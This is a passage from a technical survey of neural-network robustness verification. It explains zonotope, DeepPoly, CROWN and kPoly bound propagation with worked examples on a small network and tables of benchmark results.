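The most common way to reduce the number of symbols is boxing. The analyzer selects some symbols, adds up the absolute values of their coefficients in each neuron, and replaces them with one new symbol per neuron, whose coefficient is that total. With 1,000 neurons and 5,784 symbols, it could keep 2,000 symbols and replace the other 3,784 with 1,000 new ones, leaving 3,000. In a layer with more neurons than symbols, boxing would reduce the number of symbols little or not at all.

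Boxing leaves each neuron's own range unchanged, so the loss shows up only in the next layer. If the analyzer boxes ε3 and ε4 in the running network, x7 becomes 1 + ε1 + ε7 and x8 becomes ε2 + ε8, with the same ranges as before. The sum x7 + x8 was 1 + ε1 + ε2 + ε3, with a range of [−2, 4]. After boxing, its range is [−3, 5] because the ε4 terms no longer cancel. An analyzer that boxed every symbol after every layer would be doing interval analysis.

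Alternatively, absorption removes a symbol by enlarging the coefficients of others. Suppose two neurons are y1 = ε1 + ε2 + ½ε3 and y2 = ε1 − ε2 + ½ε3. In both neurons, the coefficient of ε3 is half that of ε1, so the analyzer can drop ε3 and replace ε1 with 1.5·ε1 without losing precision. Boxing ε3 would raise the upper bound on y1 − y2 from 2 to 3. If ε3 occurred only in y1, boxing would lose nothing, but absorption would have to spread ε3 over both ε1 and ε2, which would widen the range of y2 from [−2, 2] to [−2.5, 2.5].

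Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, therefore choose between the two methods for each symbol. They estimate how much each method would widen the ranges after the next linear step and use the one that widens them less. For boxing, the estimate compares taking absolute values before and after multiplying by the next matrix, which is also the difference between interval analysis and the smallest box. In eleven scenarios with nonlinear dynamical systems, the mixture was tighter than the best single method in most cases and took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on two kinds of system, probably because it predicted the next step inaccurately. *RAZeR* names neural networks as a possible application but does not test any. Prediction might be easier for networks, since an analyzer knows the next weight matrix in advance.

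### AI2's experiments

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on ten images from each of two data sets, with six limits on how much bright pixels could brighten, from 0.001 to 0.085. This gave 60 properties per network. On their largest fully connected network for MNIST, which had nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 properties with intervals, 43 with zonotopes and 45 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes. Intervals proved no properties at limits above 0.005. The paper also reports that the sets did better than single zonotopes at each of four limits, which would imply a total of at least 47, but the gain is small by either count.

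On the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, intervals proved 25 properties and zonotopes proved 35. With zonotopes, AI2 averaged less than ten seconds per property on the fully connected MNIST networks, while polyhedra had taken days on the smallest of them. Reluplex, the exact verifier, proved none of the 60 properties on the nine-layer MNIST network within an hour each, although it found some counterexamples.

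The results for convolutional networks were less uniform. On MNIST, intervals proved nothing at limits of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at 0.025 and 0.045. On CIFAR-10, the gap was smaller at every limit, and the two domains proved the same properties at 0.065 and 0.085. The choice of region may partly explain this, because a dark photograph has few pixels that can brighten, so either domain can prove the property.

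A zonotope can also describe input regions that a box cannot. One standard attack moves an image a small step in a direction likely to change the network's answer. The images along the way form a line segment, which a zonotope represents exactly with a single noise symbol. The smallest box around the segment would let the pixels vary independently. Gehr and colleagues used such segments to compare training methods, searching for the longest step that AI2 could prove safe. Averaged over 20 images, that step was 0.026 for an ordinary network, 0.209 for one trained against a multi-step version of the attack, and 0.031 and 0.042 for networks trained with two other defenses.

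### DeepZ's experiments

Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each data set and let all pixels vary, which is harder than brightening. On a fully connected network with 610 neurons, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and proved significantly more. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, and was up to 2.5 times as fast. The table shows DeepZ's results on the largest networks.

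| Network | Hidden neurons | Change per pixel | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

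The networks in the table were all trained with DiffAI, a certified training system, which probably left them with fewer unstable neurons. The times and percentages are therefore a poor guide to results for ordinary networks of the same size.

Adversarial training made some networks easier to certify. On an MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons, trained against changes of 0.3, DeepZ certified 95% of the properties for changes of 0.04. With the same architecture on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks were not much easier to certify than ordinary ones.

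On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 neurons, DeepZ certified 82% of the properties at a perturbation size of 0.1 with sigmoid activations but only 33% with tanh. Every sigmoid or tanh neuron adds a noise symbol unless its input is constant, so the running time hardly depends on the perturbation size.

DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the endpoints outward, so its proofs hold for the floating-point network as well. Fast-Lin does not offer this guarantee.

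### PyRAT and constrained zonotopes

PyRAT, which the French research agency CEA has developed since 2019, runs intervals and zonotopes together and intersects their bounds. It came second in the 2024 verification competition and, according to Ladner and colleagues, third in 2026. Like DeepZ, it can round outward to stay sound, but only on a CPU, so users who run it on a GPU for speed lose this protection.

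If one pass does not settle a property, PyRAT can split the problem by fixing one ReLU as active or inactive. It uses the noise symbols to help choose which one, since each symbol's coefficient at the output shows how much error that neuron's relaxation contributes. In the running network, the symbols for x5, x6 and x9 each have a coefficient of 0.375 in the output difference, while ε6, the symbol for x10, has canceled. Splitting on x8, the input to x10, would therefore not improve the bound.

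PyRAT can also add the two constraints that the parallelogram leaves out, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The result is a constrained zonotope, which is closely related to a star set. In place of linear programming, Lemesle and colleagues use a method that gives a sound bound even if it stops early. To bound x7 from below, for instance, it can subtract nonnegative multiples of x5 and x6, which the constraints keep from being negative:

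x7 ≥ minimum of (x7 − a·x5 − b·x6), for any a, b ≥ 0.

The minimum on the right is taken without the constraints, so the analyzer can compute it directly from the coefficients. With a = b = 0 it is −1, the plain zonotope bound. With a = b = ½ it is −½, and with a = b = 1 it is 0, the true minimum. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent.

Hybrid zonotopes represent a ReLU exactly. They include binary symbols, which can only be −1 or 1, so that one expression covers both linear pieces of the function. A layer of d neurons adds d binary symbols, 4d ordinary ones and 3d constraints. The representation grows linearly with the number of neurons, but finding a bound requires solving a mixed-integer problem, which can take exponential time. Lemesle and colleagues report that the method works only on small networks so far.

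### Variants from 2025 and 2026

CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, uses noise symbols to work backward from unsafe outputs to the inputs that might cause them. In an example from Koller and colleagues, the first output is 1 + ½ε1 − ½ε2 and values of 3/2 or more are unsafe, so an unsafe output requires ε1 − ε2 ≥ 1. Since ε1 and ε2 also describe the two inputs, this condition rules out seven eighths of the input square. CORA then analyzes the remaining corner, getting tighter bounds because the region is smaller, and repeats the process.

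The refinement cut the average number of subproblems by 60% on ACAS Xu and by 65% on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. It consists entirely of matrix operations, so a GPU can process many subproblems at once. On 180 problems for image classifiers, CORA proved 18 properties and found 128 counterexamples. In the 2024 competition, PyRAT had proved 22 and found 128, and α,β-CROWN had proved 24 and found 134. CORA placed sixth in the 2026 competition. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA's zonotopes to language models.

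Another variant adds terms for products of noise symbols, which an ordinary zonotope lacks. These products arise in analog chips, where manufacturing differences make the weights uncertain, so a neuron multiplies one unknown by another. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses polynomial zonotopes to represent them.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses shared symbols to compare two runs of the same network. Global robustness concerns every pair of nearby inputs in a large region. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, computes one zonotope for each input and a third for their difference. It updates the third zonotope layer by layer, so a small difference between the inputs can stay small. Subtracting the first two zonotopes at the end would give a looser bound,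 because each contains its own relaxation errors.

An earlier method for this kind of global robustness had been tested on networks with at most 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe took 1.4 seconds on a network with 500 ReLUs that recognizes human activities from 561 sensor features. It proved that if the network is more than 60% confident in its answer, no change of up to 0.001 per feature alters that answer. With the same settings, TwoSafe timed out after two hours on a particle classifier with only 80 ReLUs and 16 inputs. One difference is that the activity network was trained with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, which tends to push many of them to zero. Athavale and colleagues note that earlier work found such training helpful for other verification problems.

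## DeepPoly and CROWN: one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron

When DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU, the lines above and below the graph must be parallel, because a noise symbol shifts the output by the same amount in both directions. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues presented in 2019, lets the two lines have different slopes. It also bounds each neuron in terms of earlier neurons instead of noise symbols. To find a neuron's range, the analyzer works backward from that neuron to the inputs.

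### Two linear bounds and two numbers

DeepPoly numbers the variables in the order in which the network computes them. For each variable xi, it stores a linear lower bound pi and a linear upper bound qi,

pi(x) ≤ xi ≤ qi(x),

in which only variables with smaller indices may appear. It also stores two numbers, li and ui, that bound xi directly. An element of the domain is the set of all points that satisfy the linear bounds. With n variables there are 2n such bounds, so the running network, which has 12 variables, needs 24. A general polyhedron can have any number.

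The interval [li, ui] doesn't shrink the set of values that the linear bounds allow, because Singh and colleagues require it to contain all of them. Storing it lets the rule for the next ReLU look up its input range instead of computing it again.

For a weighted sum, both linear bounds are the sum itself, so the analysis loses no precision. A single bound can contain 1,000 variables with any coefficients, but an octagon constraint cannot. In a dense layer, these coefficients are the network's weights.

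### One lower line for each ReLU

For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, DeepPoly keeps the upper line of the triangle relaxation, y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l). For the lower line, it picks whichever of y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x encloses less area with the upper line. The area is ½·u·(u − l) for y ≥ 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) for y ≥ x, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise.

For a ReLU input x in the range [−1, 3], the lower bound y ≥ 0 gives a region of area 6 and y ≥ x gives one of area 2, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ x. DeepZ's parallelogram has an area of 3, and the triangle that uses both lower bounds has an area of 1.5. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, and the two are equal only when u = −l.

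With both lower lines, the bounds would multiply at every substitution, as they do with full polyhedra, so DeepPoly accepts the larger area.

For sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly uses the same parallel lines as DeepZ if the input range includes zero. If the range lies on one side of zero, the curve bends in only one direction, so one of the two lines can join the ends of the curve. For max pooling, the lower bound is the input with the highest lower bound. The upper bound is a constant, unless one input is certain to be the largest.

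### Back-substitution on the running network

The lower and upper bounds for x7 are both x5 + x6, so they are exact, but the next ReLU rule requires numeric bounds. Inserting the largest values of x5 and x6 would give an upper bound of 2 + 2 = 4, the same as interval analysis gives. DeepPoly instead replaces x5 and x6 with their own linear bounds and repeats this step until only inputs remain. To compute an upper bound, it uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient. For a lower bound, it does the opposite.

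In the running network, x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2]. The two candidate areas are equal, so DeepPoly uses the lower line y ≥ 0. The upper bound on x7 then develops as follows:

- x7 ≤ x5 + x6
- x7 ≤ (½·x3 + 1) + (½·x4 + 1)
- x7 ≤ ½·(x1 + x2) + ½·(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2

Since x1 is at most 1, x7 is at most 3. If the analyzer stopped one layer earlier, at x3 and x4, it would have to allow both to equal 2, and the upper bound would be 4 again. The last substitution lowers the bound because x2 cancels.

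The table lists what DeepPoly stores.

| Variable | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0 | ½·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | ½·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] |
| x10 | 0 | ½·x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5.5] |
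| x12 | x10 | x10 | [0, 2] |

The lower bound on x7 is 0, so its ReLU is stable and x9 = x7. DeepZ computed a lower bound of −1, so it had to relax this ReLU as well.

To prove the property, DeepPoly adds a variable for x11 − x12 and substitutes backward to get x5 + x6 + 1. Since x5 and x6 are at least 0, the difference is at least 1, the true minimum. Its upper bound is 4, so DeepPoly gets the same range as the approximate star set, but without solving a linear program.

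The analysis still cannot prove the harder property, x11 > x13. The difference x11 − x13 equals 3 − x9, and the bound x9 ≤ x1 + 2 allows x9 = 3, so the difference can be 0, as with the zonotope. Choosing different lower lines for x5 and x6 would not help, because this calculation uses only their upper lines. Ruling out x9 = 3 requires a constraint on x5 and x6 together.

### The cost of going back to the inputs

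An analyzer can back-substitute for a whole layer at once. Suppose each layer has n neurons. The bounds for one layer start as an n × n matrix of coefficients. To pass them through an earlier fully connected layer, the analyzer multiplies this matrix by that layer's weight matrix, which takes n³ multiplications. A ReLU layer takes only about n², because each ReLU has a single input.

Layer k requires k − 1 of these matrix products for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds. Over all L layers this adds up to L(L − 1) products, or about L²n³ multiplications.

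With 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, DeepPoly needs 90 matrix products of a billion multiplications each, or 9 × 10^10 multiplications in total. Interval analysis needs about 2Ln², or 20 million. DeepPoly therefore does 4,500 times as much work, and the ratio grows with both width and depth. Doubling the width multiplies the work by four for interval analysis and by eight for DeepPoly.

Zonotopes can require the same order of computation. If every ReLU is unstable, layer k has roughly kn noise symbols, and passing them through the layer takes kn³ multiplications. If few ReLUs are unstable, DeepZ needs far fewer multiplications. DeepPoly needs less memory, since its working matrix stays n × n at any depth.

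Some of this work is avoidable. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, by LeCates and Wu (2026), describes a tool that first runs intervals over the whole network, then back-substitutes only for neurons that are still unstable. It can skip stable neurons because a tighter range would not change their ReLU bounds. If 200 of 1,000 neurons in a layer are unstable, this reduces the work for that layer to a fifth. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that a verifier often needs only a lower or only an upper bound at the output.

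### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) independently arrived at the same bounds in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, which introduced CROWN two months before the DeepPoly paper appeared. Their aim was to find the largest perturbation for which they could prove that a network's answer stays the same, and they did not present CROWN as an abstract domain.

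CROWN also bounds each activation between two lines and works back to the inputs. It then raises the perturbation size after each successful proof and lowers it after each failure. Its stated running time for m layers of n neurons is O(m²n³), which matches the count for DeepPoly.

CROWN generalizes Fast-Lin, an earlier method that used parallel lines like DeepZ's. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 test images per network, each with a randomly chosen wrong label. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified change per pixel rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN, or 21%. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, it rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, or 26%. The average time also rose, from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds on the MNIST network and from 9 to 17 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network. This roughly twofold increase is expected because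 parallel lines have the same coefficients, so Fast-Lin carries only one matrix backward instead of two.

CROWN can choose its linear bounds for sigmoid and tanh more freely than DeepPoly. If the input range includes zero, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve again to the right of zero, so the upper and lower lines need not be parallel. Zhang and colleagues also tried quadratic bounds, but only on small networks.

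LeCates and Wu treat CROWN and DeepPoly as equivalent, but their ReLU bounds differ slightly in one case. When u = −l, CROWN uses the lower line y ≥ x and DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0. This happens for x3 and x4 in the running network, where the choice of lower line determines whether the proof succeeds.

### Why neither domain is always tighter

Like the bottom side of DeepZ's parallelogram, the lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1. If x5 and x6 both use the same slope α in the running network, then

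x7 ≥ α·x3 + α·x4 = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

DeepPoly's slope of 0 gives the exact lower bound, 0. DeepZ's parallelogram has slope ½, which gives −1. CROWN's slope of 1 gives −2. The lower bound on the output difference x7 + 1 is then −1, so CROWN's rule does not prove the property.

A small change to the network reverses which of DeepPoly and DeepZ is more precise. Adding 0.1 to both x3 and x4 makes each range over [−1.9, 2.1]. Since u is then slightly larger than −l, DeepPoly switches to a lower bound with slope 1. Its lower bound on x7 becomes −1.8 and its lower bound on x11 − x12 becomes −0.8, so the proof fails. DeepZ's slope moves only from 0.5 to 0.525. Its lower bound on x7 is −0.945, and it proves the property with a margin of about 0.27. Both methods have the same upper bound on x7, 3.15.

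For each ReLU in this example, DeepPoly chose the line that encloses the smaller area and still got a worse result. The area depends only on one neuron's input and output, while the best slope depends on how later layers use that output. If later layers combine it with the outputs of other neurons that share the same inputs, a line that encloses more area may let more of the terms cancel.

### Choosing slopes by gradient descent

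An analyzer can instead search for slopes that improve the final bound. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the slope of every unstable ReLU as an adjustable number. They compute the output bound and its gradient with respect to the slopes, move the slopes a small step, and reset any outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. Any slopes in that range give a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

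In the original running network, the lower bound on the output difference is 1 − 2α. Gradient descent lowers α from CROWN's slope of 1 to 0, which raises the bound from −1 to 1.

If the ranges of all hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as linear programming with the triangle relaxation. But those ranges come from back-substitution, so they also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and better slopes can narrow them and tighten later relaxations. Xu and colleagues found that optimized slopes could therefore give tighter bounds than a linear program whose ranges came from unoptimized bounds. They estimate that computing their bounds takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear program.

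They used these bounds in a complete verifier that splits unstable ReLUs into cases. The table compares it with BaBSR, which uses the same basic rule to choose splits but solves linear programs. Both had a time limit of one hour per property.

| CIFAR-10 network | BaBSR, average time | BaBSR, timed out | Optimized slopes, average time | Optimized slopes, timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, hard properties | 2,875 s | 35.2% | 634 s | 13.0% |
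| Wide | 3,325 s | 50.3% | 375 s | 8.5% |
| Deep | 2,855 s | 54.0% | 82 s | 1.6% |

On the hard properties, the new verifier examined an average of 96,755 cases, while BaBSR examined 1,843. The new verifier's advantage came from processing each case quickly on a GPU. Another GPU method, based on a different optimization problem, took 628 seconds on these properties, about as long as the new verifier, but was slower on the other two networks.

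Bound propagation alone is not enough for a complete verifier. Two splits can contradict each other, for instance when they assume that one neuron is positive and another negative, but the first can only be positive if the second is too. Back-substitution does not detect the contradiction and may never settle the case. Xu and colleagues therefore fall back on linear programming when splitting stops making progress.

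This method, α-CROWN, underlies α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two leading competition tools. It takes a lot of computation because every gradient step repeats the whole analysis. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) avoids some of this computation after a split by updating intermediate layers with simpler linear bounds.

Luna, the tool by LeCates and Wu, uses separate slopes for the lower and upper output bounds, because the best slope for one is often poor for the other. It also keeps the tightest range found so far for each hidden neuron. Otherwise, the search for slopes could loosen a hidden range to improve the output bound, making more neurons unstable.

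In tests with 20 gradient steps, Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA, the standard implementation, on all 11 benchmark sets. On a CPU with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, Luna returned bounds for 170 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and auto_LiRPA returned bounds for 100. On a GPU, both returned bounds for all 200, with Luna averaging 13 seconds and auto_LiRPA 25. Luna does not correct for floating-point rounding, whereas the original DeepPoly rounds outward, as DeepZ does.

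### DeepPoly's experiments

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those that a network misclassified. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, they ran DeepPoly, DeepZ, Fast-Lin and AI2 on a single thread. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most.

The remaining experiments compare parallel versions of DeepPoly and DeepZ. These are the results for fully connected networks:

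| Network | Hidden neurons | Change per pixel | DeepZ, certified | DeepPoly, certified | DeepPoly's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | up to 4 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | up to 2.5 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | over 2 |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | over 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | up to 7 |
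| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% | up to 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | up to 4.5 |

DeepPoly also left fewer neurons unstable on the two MNIST networks for which the paper reports counts. The gaps between the two analyzers are largest for sigmoid and tanh. Both analyzers bound these functions with the same lines when a neuron's input range includes zero, so DeepPoly's advantage probably comes from neurons whose input range is entirely positive or entirely negative.

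On large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, DeepPoly was slower and its lead was smaller:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Change per pixel | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97%, 5 s | 97%, 50 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50%, 39 s | 52%, 322 s |
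| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

Singh and colleagues explain that DeepZ made better use of the zero weights in convolutional layers than their version of DeepPoly. They state that DeepPoly was always more precise on their benchmarks, but the second row contradicts this. On a smaller DiffAI network for MNIST, DeepZ also proved slightly more than DeepPoly for perturbations of up to 0.1, but at 0.12 DeepPoly proved 70% and DeepZ 53%. DeepPoly's advantage thus tends to appear at larger perturbations, where more ReLUs are unstable.

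The paper also uses DeepPoly to prove that a network recognizes one image of a 3 when each pixel changes by up to 0.001 and the image is then rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was too loose, so Singh and colleagues divided the angles into 220 steps of half a degree and ran DeepPoly on a separate box for each. To make each box tight enough, they divided its step into 300 smaller ones and enclosed the results in one box. The proof took about eight minutes.

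### Shorter back-substitution

The 2019 paper suggested saving time by back-substituting fully for only some neurons, or by stopping at an earlier layer and inserting the numerical ranges there. In a network with 100 layers, full back-substitution takes 4,950 matrix products in each direction. Stopping each back-substitution after three layers reduces this to 294. The bound then excludes any cancellation that would have happened further back, such as that of x2 in the running example.

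CROWN-IBP goes further and takes the ranges of all hidden neurons from intervals, so it back-substitutes only once, from the outputs. With ten outputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this pass takes about 200 million multiplications for the lower and upper bounds together. On the running network, CROWN-IBP loses no precision, because intervals already give the right ranges for the three unstable ReLUs. In deeper networks, loose interval ranges make the ReLU relaxations larger.

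*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) compares such variants. The paper introduces Neuton, a compiler that turns a short description of an analysis into a program that handles whole layers at a time. The researchers used it to run DeepPoly on 32 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the number of layers DeepPoly back-substitutes through. On networks with standard training, precision generally kept improving with more layers. On adversarially trained networks, it improved at first and then leveled off, so full back-substitution wasted time.

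They also tested analyses that change DeepPoly in other ways:

| Analysis | Method | Mean precision | Speed compared with DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | Full back-substitution | 74% | n/a |
| SkipPoly | Goes back two layers per step | 74% | as fast or faster on 16 of 32 networks |
| ReuseCert | Reuses expressions from earlier back-substitutions | 53% | faster on 24 |
| ZID | DeepZ in early layers, intervals in the middle, DeepPoly at the end | 51% | faster on all 32 |
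| Intervals | No linear bounds | 23% | n/a |

SkipPoly treats a ReLU layer and the weighted sums before it as one step. This loses no precision because terms cannot cancel between those two layers. Another analysis, PolyZono, keeps both DeepPoly's bounds and a zonotope. It was slower than DeepPoly on every network in this benchmark and no more precise, even though zonotopes are tighter in some cases.

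Block summaries let back-substitution reach distant layers in fewer steps. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) divide a network into blocks of several layers. Their analyzer, BBPoly, stores bounds on each block's outputs in terms of its inputs, so later back-substitutions can cross the block in one step. BBPoly can also stop back-substitution after a set number of steps. Because a whole block counts as one step, it reaches further back than it would if the same limit counted single layers.

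In the running network, the summary for the first block is

2·x1 ≤ x7 ≤ x1 + 2 and
½·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 ≤ x8 ≤ −½·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.

These bounds use lower lines of slope 1, because BBPoly breaks ties as CROWN does. BBPoly reaches an upper bound of x7 + ½·x8 + 2 for x11. It then substitutes the summaries of x7 and x8 and gets 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5, which is at most 6. Substituting one layer at a time gives a tighter bound of 5.5. The summary of x7 replaces x6 with its upper bound, while the summary of x8 replaces x6 with its lower bound. Layer-by-layer substitution first combines the x6 terms into ½·x6, so it needs only the upper bound.

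The first summary also shows that going back further can make a bound worse. The expression 2·x1 can fall to −2, but x5 + x6 is at least 0 because neither x5 nor x6 is ever negative. BBPoly avoids this by computing a numerical bound at every layer it reaches and keeping the best one.

On Zhong and colleagues' computer, DeepPoly took about 40 hours to analyze one image on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. BBPoly analyzed networks with up to a million neurons in about an hour or less per image, with precision that Zhong and colleagues describe as comparable. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster implementation of the full method that can handle even larger networks without shortening back-substitution.

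## kPoly and PRIMA: relations among small groups of neurons

DeepPoly, DeepZ and the approximate star sets all relax each ReLU separately, and on the running network all three prove only that x7 ≤ 3, although the true maximum is 2. Better lines for the individual neurons would not lower this bound. kPoly and PRIMA, two verifiers developed mainly at ETH Zurich, prove a tighter bound by relaxing small groups of ReLUs together, much as ELINA groups related program variables into small blocks.

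### The limit for separate ReLUs

The triangle is the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU. An analyzer that applies it to every unstable neuron and solves the resulting linear programs exactly gets bounds at least as tight as those of DeepPoly, CROWN or any other method that relates each ReLU's output only to its own input. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how tight these best-case bounds are. They also proved that the same limit applies to some methods based on a dual optimization problem, although these methods seem to avoid relaxing the ReLUs.

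Salman and colleagues' procedure, LP-ALL, solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron to find its tightest range, then uses these ranges to draw the triangles. A last set of programs bounds the differences between the outputs. The programs within a layer are independent, so the team spread them over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that a network misclassifies, either as they are or after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower limit on this share and a verifier gives an upper limit. The exact verifier had an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time. The last column is for a fast method that computes linear bounds without solving linear programs.

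| Training | Change per pixel | Attack | Exact verifier | LP-ALL | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

In the first three rows, LP-ALL leaves open between 56% and 74% of the gap between the fast method and the exact verifier's upper limit. The true gap may be larger, because the exact verifier did not finish every image. LP-ALL closes nearly the whole gap in the last row, but that network misclassifies 39% of the unmodified images.

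Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest change that each method could certify on ten images per data set. For ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the smallest change with which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change LP-ALL could certify. Some of this gap may arise because the attack can miss smaller changes that also work.

### The missing constraint

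At the input (1, 0) of the running network, x5 and x6 are both 1, but their triangle relaxations allow each to be as high as 1.5, so x7 can reach 3.

What the triangles leave out is that |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2. For any number x, 2·max(0, x) − x equals |x|, so this relation becomes a linear constraint on the inputs and outputs of both ReLUs:

(2·x5 − x3) + (2·x6 − x4) ≤ 2.

The triangles only limit each bracket to at most 2, so they allow a sum of 4. Since x3 + x4 = 2·x1, the joint constraint gives x7 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

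A linear program with this constraint finds the exact range of x11 − x12, which is [1, 3]. The upper bound on x11 falls from 5.5 to 5, its true maximum. The program also proves the harder property, x11 > x13, which intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly all failed to prove, because x11 − x13 equals 3 − x9 and x9 is now at most 2.

### How kPoly finds joint constraints

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced kPoly and used the same first layer as an example. kPoly runs DeepPoly first and divides the neurons of a layer into groups of k only if DeepPoly fails to prove the property.

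For each group, kPoly encloses the possible inputs in a small polyhedron. It uses DeepPoly's bounds to find the largest value of every sum of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, not all 0. This gives 3^k − 1 constraints, so for k = 2 there are eight, which form an octagon. In the running network, x3 + x4 is 2·x1 and x3 − x4 is 2·x2, so both lie between −2 and 2, and the octagon reduces to exactly the diamond of possible pairs.

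Octagons did badly on wide layers because they could not store the weighted sums that relate neurons to their inputs. Here back-substitution handles the weighted sums, and the octagon only has to store the result. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, back-substitution gives the exact bound z1 + z2 ≤ 2, while an octagon analysis gave z1 + z2 ≤ 1,998.

kPoly next splits the polyhedron by the sign of each input. This gives up to 2^k pieces, and within a piece every ReLU is linear. It then takes the convex hull of the pieces in a space with 2k dimensions, one for each input and output in the group. The diamond splits into four triangles, whose hull has five corners:

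| x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

This hull has five faces, given by the two lower bounds for each ReLU and the joint constraint. Two separate triangles need six inequalities, because each has its own upper line. The joint constraint implies both of these lines.

Finally, kPoly adds the inequalities from all groups to a linear program for the network and uses that program to check the property. On fully connected networks, it also uses linear programs to narrow the ranges of hidden neurons, which makes DeepPoly's relaxations in later layers smaller.

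### Choosing groups in a wide layer

The work per group grows quickly with k, and the number of possible groups grows even faster.

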